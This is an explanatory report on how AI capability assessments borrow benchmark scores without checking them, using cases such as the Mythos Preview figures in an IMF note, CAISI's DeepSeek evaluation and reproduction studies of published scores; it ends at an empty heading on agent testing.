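# Using outside data and benchmark results in AI assessments without checking them independently

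## What does it mean to rely on outside data without checking it?

An AI assessment is a document that states what an AI system can do, or what risk it poses, so that someone can act on it. AI companies assess their own models, and governments, central banks and research institutes assess models built by others. Most assessments draw on outside data, meaning figures, test results or reports that the assessor did not produce. These are often scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare models. A bank supervisor who wants to know how well a model can break into software will usually look up such a score, because running the test takes money, staff and access to the model.

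Developers also reuse each other's benchmark scores. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviewed 40 technical reports on open-weight language models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and found that 22 took some or all of their comparison scores from other reports. Eight reran the competing models under the same setup.

### A score in an IMF note

*Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, a note for the International Monetary Fund (IMF) by Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), includes a box on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026 and withheld from public release because of its hacking abilities. According to the box, the model scored 83.1% on CyberGym, a benchmark built from real software flaws, 100% on Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking competitions, and 84% on a test of attacks on the Firefox browser.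 One conclusion the IMF economists draw from the case as a whole is that financial systems cannot count on developers' restrictions alone and need stronger safeguards of their own.

The economists ran none of these tests. The scores come from Anthropic, which published them in a system card, the document in which a developer reports tests of a model, usually at release. The 83.1% is therefore a first-party result, meaning that the model's developer reported it. Later in the same note, the economists warn authorities against relying too heavily on benchmark scores or developers' certifications, which is good advice that also applies to the scores in their own box.

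A third-party result comes from someone other than the model's developer. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on its own hacking tasks, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *A Mythos moment?*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), base their account of the model's abilities on AISI's numbers. AISI has less to gain from a high score than the developer does, but its numbers are still outside data to the BIS, and the bulletin doesn't report any rerun of the tests. AISI's results also don't verify the 83.1%, because AISI used different tests, and that score could be wrong even if both sets of results support the same conclusion.

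### Five levels of checking

An assessor can quote a figure like this from a secondary account, trace it to its primary source, read the method and logs behind it, rerun part of the test, or reproduce the test in full. Each of these is more demanding than the one before.

A national supervisor who copies the 83.1% figure from the IMF note also copies any mistake that Anthropic or the IMF made, and will notice it only if the number looks absurd or another account contradicts it. Accounts do sometimes conflict. For example, Adrian and colleagues report in an annex that Mythos Preview's success rate on AISI's expert-level tasks was 73%, while Aldasoro and colleagues report 68.6%. Both credit AISI, and neither explains the difference.

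Tracing a figure establishes its provenance, meaning who produced it, when, how and from what. In the AISI case, the IMF economists cite a post of April 13, whereas the BIS chart comes from a post of April 30, so the two percentages may be separate measurements and neither is necessarily wrong. For CyberGym, Anthropic gives the score as 0.83 in the cyber chapter of its system card, which matches the quoted figure.

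Tracing a number to its source can also show that it is out of date. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, a July 2024 essay by Chan, examines the launch of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic compared Opus with GPT-4 using scores that OpenAI had published in March 2023, although OpenAI had since released newer versions. Opus scored lower than the newer GPT-4 Turbo on more than half of the benchmarks for which both models had scores. Chan thinks that specific benchmark claims are almost always correct but that the headlines based on them are misleading. If so, confirming that a number appears in its source does little to prevent mistakes, because the problem is usually how people interpret the number.

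For that an assessor has to read the method. The test setup consists of the prompts, tools, sampling settings, number of attempts and computing budget that the testers used. On CyberGym, according to Anthropic, Mythos Preview tried each of 1,507 tasks once. In each task it received a high-level description of a flaw that someone had already found in open-source software, and it had to reproduce that flaw. The IMF box describes the 83.1% as a score for "vulnerability research", and many readers will picture a model discovering unknown holes. CyberGym does not test that. The neighbouring figures shrink a little as well:

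- The 100% on Cybench covers 35 of the benchmark's 40 challenges, because Anthropic's infrastructure could not run the rest.
- The Firefox test left out the browser's process sandbox, a layer of defence that a real attacker would also have to get past, and almost every successful attack used the same two bugs.

Anthropic disclosed all of this. It dropped out on the way to the IMF's readers.

Logs, the step-by-step records of what a model did on each task, can reveal mistakes that a total score doesn't show. While preparing its Cybench results, Anthropic found that its grading had marked some successful answers as wrong. Outsiders can also check logs without rerunning the benchmark. For ExploitBench, another hacking benchmark, Anthropic ran the Claude models itself and then gave all results and transcripts to the benchmark's authors, who verified them. But logs cover only the runs that took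 place, so they can't show what the same model would have scored under different settings.

Rerunning even part of a test can show that, and CyberGym is a good example. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic compared the new model's score of 0.83 with 0.67 for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. The following week, in a footnote to the launch announcement for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic raised the Opus 4.6 score from 66.6 to 73.8. It had adjusted its harness, the software that passes tasks to the model and carries out its commands, to improve elicitation, the testers' effort to get a model's best performance. The model and the benchmark were unchanged. The revision cut Mythos Preview's lead from 16.5 points to 9.3. The footnote has no revised score for Mythos Preview, so it is unclear whether the new settings would have raised its score too.

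A partial rerun can miss small errors. If an assessor draws 100 of the 1,507 tasks at random and the model solves about 83 of them, the margin of error is roughly seven points. That is precise enough to expose a score that should have been 60%, but too imprecise to reliably detect a shift the size of the Opus 4.6 revision. A rerun also may not show why two scores differ. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmark tests, once measured 55% where a developer had reported 65%, and attributed the gap to differences in setup that it could not identify.

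Full reproduction means rerunning all 1,507 tasks with the same model and setup to see whether the result is the same. This catches lucky runs, faulty configurations and scores picked from the best of several tries. It would also show that the decimal in 83.1 means little, since with one attempt per task chance alone can move the total by up to about a point. The assessor also needs the right version of the model, which can be difficult to ensure. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes two versions of Mythos Preview, an early internal one and the stronger one that went to partners in April. Some outside testers had used the early one, which contributed to a public argument over whether the model was really ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

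Reproducing a benchmark result exactly also reproduces any problems with the benchmark. Epoch AI judged that about 5% of CyberGym's tasks describe the flaw too vaguely to be solvable as intended, and it suspects that the best models have essentially reached the ceiling. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, would inflate the second score as much as the first. Rerunning the test also doesn't check its construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability it is said to measure. Confirming the 83.1% score would not show how well Mythos Preview finds new flaws. Epoch AI thinks the public evidence on that ability is unclear, partly because Anthropic's partners were spending far more on the search than anyone had before.

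All five levels concern a single figure. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a separate scale of four assurance levels for audits of whole AI companies. At the lower levels, an auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible. An assessor who reruns a benchmark through a developer's own service likewise trusts that the service runs the model the developer tested.

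### Why assessors seldom reproduce results

Benchmark results are rarely reproduced. In the database behind *Evaluation Cards* (2026), 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs have a score from only one party. Laziness may explain some of this, but there are also real obstacles to reproducing results.

Cost is the most obvious reason for not checking outside data. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that one full simulated attack on a company network costs $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview. AISI gave each model ten attempts, so repeating the experiment for Mythos Preview alone could cost $50,000 to $100,000. Even Epoch AI, which tests models as a core activity, uses some outside results because running those benchmarks itself would be "prohibitively expensive".

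Researchers cannot rerun a benchmark on a model they cannot access, however much money they have. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners through Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive use, so an economist outside that group could not have rerun CyberGym on it. Old models also become unavailable. Chan noted that by 2024 outside researchers had no way to test one of the GPT-3.5 models that developers had used for comparison.

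Many test questions are kept private because published questions leak into training data. For FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, Epoch AI makes its logs public for only 10 of the questions. An outsider can read the score and a handful of examples but has to take the rest on trust.

Hazardous subject matter further limits what outsiders can see. The Firefox test consists of working ways to break into a real browser, but Anthropic built it from flaws that the next version of Firefox had fixed. No similar fix exists for a set of questions about making pathogens, and publishing it with a model's answers would spread dangerous knowledge. Brundage and colleagues want much more outside scrutiny of AI companies but accept that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential. They propose letting auditors see the material under strict terms.

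Time also limits independent checking. Outside partners tested an early version of Mythos Preview on AI research tasks before release, but Anthropic describes that testing as "severely time constrained" and so treats the results as a lower bound on what the model can do. Assessors who start later may find that the model is replaced before they finish. Anthropic released a successor, Claude Mythos 5, in June 2026, the same month the IMF note appeared. A team that had spent two months reproducing the April scores would have finished with results for the previous model.

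An assessor who cannot check outside data can still tell readers that it is unchecked. Banco de España's *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026) covers the same model as the IMF note, for much the same audience. The bank did no more testing than the IMF economists did, but it tells readers that the available information is limited to Anthropic's own announcements, that nobody has fully and independently validated the model's abilities, and that the disclosure may partly serve as commercial positioning.

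### Deciding evidence and background evidence

How much checking a figure needs depends on how much the conclusion relies on it. Background evidence gives context, and correcting it would not change the conclusion. The 83.1% score in the IMF note is background evidence. Adrian and colleagues call the Mythos case "illustrative", and their recommendations (limit how far an intruder can spread, prepare to recover, coordinate across borders) would be the same if the true score were 75%.

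Deciding evidence is evidence whose correction would change the conclusion. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several AI companies released new models with additional safeguards in 2025 after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Those test results were deciding evidence because, if a flawed test had wrongly ruled out the danger, the companies might have released the models without the extra safeguards.

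The same number can be used in either way. A regulator might require special controls for any model that scores above 70% on CyberGym. Claude Opus 4.6 would have been exempt at 66.6% but subject to the controls at 73.8%, so the decision would have depended entirely on the settings of a harness that the regulator had probably never heard of.

The deciding evidence is sometimes qualitative. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic concludes that the model does not cross the company's threshold for automating AI research. Some of the evidence comes from an index of model capability that draws partly on Epoch AI's public scores, which outsiders can at least look up. But Anthropic says the most significant factor is its staff's experience of using the model every day, in which the model did not seem close to replacing senior researchers. Anthropic concedes that the basis for this judgement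 is hard to make clear to others.

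## Which outside data do published AI assessments rely on?

Assessors seldom rerun the tests they quote, so they differ mainly in how else they check outside figures and how much they tell readers about the sources.

### A synthesis checked by reviewers

The second *International AI Safety Report* synthesizes existing research, so almost every figure in it is outside data. Bengio and colleagues list 1,451 references and draw on evidence published before December 2025. The report therefore doesn't cover Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months after it came out.

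Expert review takes the place of reproducing results. Outside specialists read early drafts. A combined draft then went to a panel of nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, a group of senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers incorporated comments "where appropriate". Reviewers can catch a misread study or an overstated claim, but they usually can't tell whether a test result in a system card is correct, because they see the same published number as the writers. The exceptions are reviewers at the company that produced the number, and they have a stake in it. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI all took part in the industry review.

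Bengio and colleagues use an asterisk in their reference list to mark "industry-affiliated references", which they define as papers that a for-profit AI company published, or "for which more than half of the authors are affiliated with such a company". Readers can therefore easily see when a sentence relies on company evidence.

The asterisk doesn't indicate whether anyone checked the result, or whether the company was describing its own product. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 has one, and so does a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean on compressing neural networks. The definition also doesn't cover funding or data, so a paper by university researchers gets no asterisk even if a company gave them the figures they analyse.

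A missing asterisk does not prove independence either. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind most current language models, lacks one, as do the papers on the robotics model PaLM-E and the protein model AlphaFold 3. Google or its sister companies employed most of each paper's authors. The papers appeared in a journal or in conference proceedings, which may be why the asterisk was left off, although they should still have been marked under the second half of the definition.

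### Following the references on cyberattacks

The cyberattack section of the report depends heavily on company sources. It cites two threat reports from OpenAI, one from Google Cloud and one from Anthropic for its claim that hackers linked to governments use AI to improve their operations. All four references have asterisks, and Bengio and colleagues attribute the claim in the text to security analyses by AI developers, so a careful reader can tell what kind of evidence supports it.

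Nobody outside those companies can reproduce these findings, because each company describes accounts on its own service and only it has the logs. There is still some reason to believe the reports, because it is unflattering for a developer to admit that criminals use its product, and three companies with different customers describe much the same thing. But such reports also make the company look vigilant and its models look powerful.

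Summaries attribute claims less clearly than the body text does. The body of the section says "one AI developer reported" that an attacker had automated 80–90% of the effort of an intrusion, citing only Anthropic. The key-points box at the top of the section mentions at least one real incident of semi-autonomous hacking in which humans stepped in only at critical decisions. This is evidently the same case, but the box presents it as established fact without mentioning that the source is a developer.

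A similar problem affects a figure that didn't come from an AI company. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a contest in which one AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities that the organisers had introduced into real-world software. The executive summary describes them as vulnerabilities "present in real software", so a policymaker who reads only the summary will probably not realise that the organisers planted them. An asterisk could not help here because the problem is the wording, not the source.

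The section also has a table of trends in cyberattacks, with quotations from 14 sources. Eleven have asterisks. The other three are the World Economic Forum, the US intelligence community and the European Union's diplomatic service, all in the rows on phishing and influence operations. In the two rows on stealing data and developing attacks, every source is a company. Several are security firms, such as CrowdStrike, Zscaler and Dragos. Few people would call them AI companies, but marking them was sensible because a firm that sells protection has a reason to report growing threats.

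In both of those rows, Bengio and colleagues judge that AI's contribution is probably secondary to other factors, and they warn that incident reports and threat intelligence "rarely allow for confident attribution". This caution seems about right, because all of the evidence comes from interested parties.

Other claims have broader support. Seven references support the statement that AI helps people find software vulnerabilities, and only two of them have asterisks. Several of the seven describe benchmarks that a skeptic with enough money could rerun. The chapter on biological weapons has narrower support. Its chart comparing AI systems with human experts shows the best models approaching or exceeding expert scores, but it draws on only four documents, all from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

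### Scores copied between developers

A reference to a developer's own document doesn't always lead to the original source of a score, because developers also take scores from elsewhere. In *The novelty exposed*, a November 2026 study of 40 technical reports, 22 reports took comparison scores from elsewhere, 8 reran the competing models, and 8 included any third-party evaluation. In the study's coding table, only the report on Mistral 7B, a small French model from 2023, combines a full rerun of its competitors with a third-party evaluation.

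Copying a score is sometimes the only option, for instance when a developer can't run a competitor's model. But readers need to know which scores are copied, because test setups differ. The coding table suggests that they often can't be sure:

- In 16 of the 22 reports that copied scores, the developers had rerun some models and taken scores for others, so a single comparison can mix different setups.
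- For 11 of the remaining 18 reports, the table records no information on whether the developers copied scores.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, maintains a software library for running them. The library's documentation linked to 64 eligible reports, and the study drew a random sample of 40, stratified by year. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each sampled report separately and gave a verbatim quote for each answer. A script confirmed that the quotes existed, and a third model, Grok 4.7, settled disagreements. The first two models agreed about copying for 82% of reports, about rerunning for 85% and about third-party evaluation for 93%.

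No human has checked the coding yet, and even a real quote can be misread. Sampling error is a smaller problem because the sample covers 40 of 64 reports, so the true share that copied scores is probably within about ten percentage points of the sample's 55%. The sample's omissions are a bigger problem. It could not include 80 of the library's model designs because their documentation has no link to a paper on arXiv, a site for research preprints. These are also the least documented designs in the library, according to the study. Only 12 of the 40 reports date from 2025 or 2026. The sample also leaves out closed models, although Chan's example of Anthropic comparing Claude 3 Opus with OpenAI's published GPT-4 scores shows that their developers copy scores too.

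*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers both closed and open models. It collects every benchmark that 11 developers highlighted when announcing 139 models in 2025. Of these 231 benchmarks, 63.2% were highlighted by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release.

An assessor who compares two developers' models using only their announcements will therefore often find a score for only one of them. Baack and colleagues looked only at press releases and blog posts, so the missing score may be in a system card. Still, the announcements overlap so little that a comparison based on them covers only the few benchmarks that several companies chose to advertise.

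### Leaderboard results in Epoch AI's database

Assessors can take scores from a database instead of collecting them from announcements. Epoch AI maintains one that stores its own test results and results from elsewhere in separate tables.

For its internal runs, Epoch AI uses documented settings and repeats most tests. It runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and shows the uncertainty in the average. Readers can open the logs for most of these benchmarks and see how the software scored each answer. The logs are useful because in-house tests can also mislead. For example, Yi-34B-Chat, an older model, scored 15% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from random guessing, because it failed to put its answers in the required format and the scoring software gave no credit for those.

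Epoch AI prioritises outside benchmarks that capture economically valuable real-world tasks, have rigorous evaluation, are widely cited by researchers and practitioners, and cost too much for Epoch AI to run itself.

These criteria apply to the benchmark, not to each score on it. For the scores, Epoch AI uses official leaderboards where it can and relies on the benchmark's creators to verify submissions. It tells readers that it has less insight into these results than into its own. The arrangement is reasonable, but Epoch AI is least likely to have run the tests that come closest to real work, because they tend to be long and expensive.

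Benchmark creators aren't always neutral either. In Baack and colleagues' data on the benchmarks that developers advertise, 43.9% of benchmark authors worked in industry and 39.0% in academia. Epoch AI's database covers a different set of benchmarks, but the two sets overlap. Both include GPQA Diamond, for example.

Epoch AI's strongest point is recording where outside data comes from. Each outside data point has entries in the "Source" and "Source link" columns, so a user can trace a number to its origin in a minute or two. Users may not pass that information on, however. Epoch AI's *AI Benchmarking Hub* (2024) includes a ready-made citation that names only Epoch AI, and a request to credit the original sources of outside data. Someone who pastes in the citation and ignores the request will make a leaderboard entry look like an Epoch AI measurement. The scores also reach places the citations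 don't, such as Anthropic's capability index.

### Borrowed votes in the AI Index

Journalists and policymakers often get their figures from the AI Index, an annual survey of the field by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The technical chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites sources under its charts and notes that its Arena leaderboard data were exported in March 2026. Arena is a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, and it turns the votes into chess-style ratings.

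Three of the chapter's main findings are based on Arena ratings: the leading companies have converged, the gap between US and Chinese models has effectively closed, and closed models have again pulled slightly ahead of open-weight ones. The chapter also includes a warning that a high Arena rating may partly reflect adaptation to the platform, since developers may be able to test several variants of a model there before publishing one. Stanford HAI lists this warning among its highlights, but a reader who takes a number from the charts won't see it.

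Stanford HAI also expresses the difference between ratings as a percentage, which makes it harder to interpret. The top closed model had 1,503 points and the top open-weight model 1,454, which the chapter describes as a lead of 3.4% (3.3% in the list of highlights). But chess-style ratings have no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, its predictions would stay the same, but the lead would shrink to 2%. It is more informative to give the share of votes the closed model would be expected to win, which is about 57% for a 49-point gap under the usual chess formula.

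Stanford HAI also converts benchmark scores so that they can be compared with each other. It divides the best score of each year by a human baseline, so 100% means as good as a person. On this scale, performance on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from about 60% in 2024 to nearly 100% in 2025, but the same chapter lists unconverted scores of around 77% for two leading models from the autumn of 2025.

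The chapter explains the conversion, but the landing page for Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), where most people will see the number, does not. It reports the jump from 60% to near 100% without mentioning a human baseline next to the figures. Many readers will conclude that models could solve almost every task in the benchmark by the end of 2025.

The chapter may also contain a plain mistake. Stanford HAI warns of invalid questions in popular benchmarks and gives a rate of 42% for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The figure comes from a 2025 study by Truong and colleagues, who built a method for flagging suspicious questions for expert review. The vertical axis of the AI Index's chart is labeled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that turn out to be faulty, not the share of all questions. The chapter also reports that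 the method reached a precision of up to 84%, and 42 out of 50 is exactly 84%, so the chart may show counts mislabeled as percentages. In either case, it would be unsafe to quote the 42% as GSM8K's error rate without reading the original study.

A source line makes this sort of error possible to find. Comparing the label on a chart with the sentence next to it was enough to find this one, without a new experiment.

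### A government agency that ran its own tests

In April 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested DeepSeek V4, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI placed the model on a common scale built from 16 benchmarks and 35 models. The benchmarks cover hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. A model that scores 200 points higher than another on this scale has three times the odds of solving a given task.

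CAISI used outside data as a comparison for its own results. It reports that DeepSeek V4 does better on DeepSeek's own evaluations than on CAISI's. According to DeepSeek's figures, the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, which would put it roughly two months behind the leading US models. CAISI's tests put the lag at about eight months (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). An official deciding how urgently to respond to Chinese progress might well act differently on eight months than on two, so the developer's scores would be decisive evidence for that decision.

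The gap between the two sets of evaluations CAISI compared doesn't show that DeepSeek published false numbers, because a developer can get a flattering picture just by choosing benchmarks on which its model does well. DeepSeek's technical report is one of the 40 in *The novelty exposed*. The coding table indicates that DeepSeek reran some of the competing models, and it lists no third-party evaluation. CAISI supplied one, but it isn't a disinterested party, since it is a US government agency comparing American models with Chinese ones. CAISI does publish its method and margins of error, so readers have less need to take its evaluation on trust.

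In its assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, CAISI puts its own findings and the developer's under separate headings. In the developer's entry for hacking, CAISI states that Z.ai reported no benchmark results. This is helpful because readers then know there are no developer results to look for.

Testing of this kind can be quick. CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, jointly examined the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on July 16, 2026. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) while the model's weights, due by July 27, were still unreleased.

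### What each document borrows and discloses

| Document | Outside data used | Disclosure made |
|---|---|---|
| Second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio and colleagues) | Nearly everything, from 1,451 references that include company threat reports and system cards | Numbered references, asterisks on industry-affiliated papers and notes on evidence gaps; some attributions are missing from the summaries |
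| 40 technical reports on open-weight models, as coded in *The novelty exposed* | Comparison scores from other reports in 22 of the 40 | Uneven; for 11 reports, the coding has no information on whether scores are copied |
| Benchmark database (Epoch AI) | Leaderboard and other published results, mainly for benchmarks too expensive to run in-house | Separate tables for internal and external runs, with a source and link for each outside data point |
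| AI Index 2026, technical chapter (Stanford HAI) | Arena ratings, published benchmark scores and other researchers' studies | Source lines under charts and general warnings; the landing page omits the human-baseline conversion |
| Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 (CAISI) | The developer's own scores, as a comparison | A statement that the developer's results are better than CAISI's, with margins of error and a method appendix |

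## How well do published benchmark scores hold up when someone else runs the test?

No one appears to have rerun a random sample of published AI benchmark scores, so the share that would hold up is unknown. The evidence is patchy and comes from a large database in which some scores disagree, a few careful reruns, and some well-documented disputes about individual models. It suggests that scores on simple question-and-answer tests can usually be reproduced to within a few points. Scores for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, can change by ten points or more when the test setup changes.

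### Disagreements in a database of 102,000 results

The database behind *Evaluation Cards* holds about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The researchers matched names, so that "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" count as one model, and compared the scores without rerunning any tests.

This produced 49,865 model-benchmark pairs. Only one party reported a score for 98.2% of them, and that party was usually not the developer. Many results come from leaderboards that cover hundreds of models. Developers are the sole source for 15.1% of entries on agentic benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks, so outside checks on developers' scores are scarcest for agentic benchmarks, where scores depend most on setup.

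Scores can only be compared when at least two organisations report the same metric for the same model and benchmark. The database has 181 groups of scores that meet this condition. In 94 of them (51.9%), the gap between the highest and lowest score is more than 5% of the metric's range. For an accuracy score from 0 to 100, that is a gap of more than five points, such as between 70 and 76.

*Evaluation Cards* also gives a much lower figure. Scores diverge in 7.2% of the pairs with several reporters, or roughly 65 of about 900. But most of the 900 probably have no two comparable scores. MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, alone has 166 models with results from two or more organisations, almost as many as the 181 comparable groups in the whole database. The 7.2% therefore seems to count many pairs as agreeing when their scores can't be compared, and 51.9% is the better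 measure of disagreement.

The 5% threshold ignores chance, which matters for small benchmarks, so the result doesn't show that half of all published scores are wrong. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPQA* documentation reports one run of GPT-5.1 on the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond, with a score of 65.2% and a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of 3.4 points. If two testers each ran such a model once, their scores could differ by more than five points up to 30% of the time through chance alone.

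Some scores may also differ because the testers ran different models. *Evaluation Cards* reports two MMLU-Pro scores for Llama 3.2, 20.9% from Hugging Face and 61.8% from Arcadia Impact, a testing organisation. Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, so they may not have tested the same one.

A source that publishes a benchmark score may not have run the test itself. For GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of math problems, the lowest score in the database is 84.7%, from the website LLM Stats, and the highest is 98.9%, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. But LLM Stats largely collects scores that others report. Its page for the GPQA benchmark lists 221 self-reported results and no verified ones.

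Pairs with several reporters are also unusual. People tend to retest famous models on popular benchmarks, where mature testing software should improve agreement, but they also retest scores that look suspicious, which should reduce it. It is hard to say which effect is larger, so the 51.9% may not apply to scores that nobody has repeated.

The threshold also misses small differences that can change a ranking. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* of October 2024 gives the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores of 88.7%, 89.3% and 90.5% on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, depending on how Anthropic prompted the model. GPT-4o's score in the same table is 88.7%, so Claude's lead ranges from zero to 1.8 points, and is 0.6 points with matching prompts.

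### Missing settings

Resolving a disagreement over a score requires knowing how each party ran the test. *Evaluation Cards* checks whether results report the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and the maximum output length. For agentic benchmarks, it also checks for the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lack at least one required field. Every agentic result lacks both the plan and the limits.

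This is a lenient standard because a result could meet it without any record of the hardware or the random seed, both of which can affect a rerun.

Database entries for developers' benchmark scores include fewer details about how the test was run than entries for third parties' scores. In 180 cases where both a developer and a third party reported a score for the same model and benchmark, the developers' entries filled in 0.0% of the basic fields on average and the third parties' entries 16.6%. The developers' figure may slightly understate what they disclose, because a field stays empty if a developer published the setting in a PDF and nobody copied it into the database. But developers often do leave settings out. Anthropic's table of scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, gives the general style of prompting for GPQA Diamond but not the temperature or the number of runs.

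### A rerun of fourteen benchmarks

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes the public repository that supplies the results for *Evaluation Cards*. The researchers also reran fourteen benchmarks from HELM, a Stanford testing framework with public records, on three small open-weight models (Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B). They compared their results with the official ones question by question, which is stricter than comparing totals because two runs can get different questions right and still have the same score.

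Of the 42 comparisons, 39 involved the same questions on both sides. In most of these the scores largely matched, but the exceptions are instructive:

- **Different questions.** On Entity-Matching, which asks whether two product listings describe the same item, the official run and the rerun had no questions in common. Both used the same recipe, data and random seed. However, a newer version of a standard data library sorted the rows differently, so the same seed picked 1,000 different examples.
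- **Empty answers.** On a reasoning test, Pythia's official score was zero because each of its answers began with a line break. HELM treated the line break as a signal to stop and deleted everything after it. In the rerun, which used different software to run the model, Pythia produced visible answers and scored slightly above zero.
- **Randomness.** On WikiFact, a test of factual recall, about 92% of the individual scores matched for all three models. HELM runs this test at a high temperature, so answers vary.

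The WikiFact figure is about what chance would produce, though it sounds like a modest failure. If a model has probability *p* of answering a question correctly, two independent runs will be both right or both wrong with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². A model with a 4% chance on every question would get the same result in both runs 92% of the time, mostly by being wrong twice.

Some small differences remained, mainly for Pythia, and Batzner and colleagues could not determine their cause. Conditions for the rerun were favourable because the models could be downloaded, the software was public and every answer had been saved. Without the saved answers, the Entity-Matching problem would have been almost impossible to find, because the question numbers on the two sides matched.

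The choice of testing framework can matter much more than any of this. Batzner and colleagues cite Meta's LLaMA 65B, which scored 63.7% on MMLU in HELM and 48.8% in another popular framework. *Rollout Cards* (2026), a catalogue of such discrepancies, includes a 15.6-point gap for GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified. It also includes a 24.6-point gap that arose within a single framework when only the prompt template changed.

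### Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond

When Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, it reported a score of 65.0% on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI ran the model on the same benchmark 16 times and got an average of 55%, with an error of 3 points. The gap equals about 20 of the benchmark's 198 questions.

Chance explains only part of the gap. If Anthropic's score were exact, the gap would be 10 / 3 = 3.3 standard errors, which happens by chance about once in a thousand times. But if Anthropic's score came from a single run, it had a standard error of √(0.65 × 0.35 / 198), or 3.4 points. The combined standard error is then √(3² + 3.4²) = 4.5 points, so the gap is 2.2 standard errors, which happens by chance about 3% of the time.

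Even 3% is too high, because Anthropic and Epoch AI used the same questions. A single run with a score of 55% has a standard error of 3.5 points. If all of that error came from randomness in the model's answers, averaging 16 runs would cut it to 0.9 points. Epoch AI's standard error was still about 3 points, so most of it must come from the choice of questions in the benchmark, which was the same for both testers. The model's score therefore probably varied by only about two points from one run to the next, though this estimate is rough because Epoch AI rounds its standard error. With that much variation, even the best of 16 runs would typically beat the average by just three or four points.

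That leaves at least six points to be explained by the test setup. Both testers asked the model to reason step by step without showing it worked examples. Epoch AI used the default temperature and no system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer can give a model), and it gave no credit for answers in the wrong format. Anthropic may have done any of these differently. It probably didn't use majority voting, in which the model answers many times and the most common answer counts, because it labels a score that does use it in the same table. That score is for a mathematics contest, where voting over 64 answers raised the result from 16.0% to 27.6%.

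The previous version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows a similar pattern. Anthropic reported a score of 59.4%, while Epoch AI reported 54%. Two gaps in the same direction suggest a lasting difference in method. The upgrade also looks smaller in Epoch AI's results, with a gain of about one point compared with 5.6 points in Anthropic's.

But this case is not typical. Epoch AI later compared published GPQA Diamond scores with its own for one leading model from each of eight developers and found no statistically significant differences.

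| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

Epoch AI concludes that systematic overestimation is rare. This seems right for large errors, but the test could not detect small ones because a gap had to exceed about four to six points to count as significant. Apart from the Mistral score, which came from an outside evaluator that the company endorsed, developers reported seven scores themselves. Six of these are higher than Epoch AI's, and across all seven the developers' scores are 1.1 points higher on average. That might reflect a slight bias in the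 developers' favour or just luck, but a one-point difference doesn't matter for most purposes.

### Why agents are harder to test

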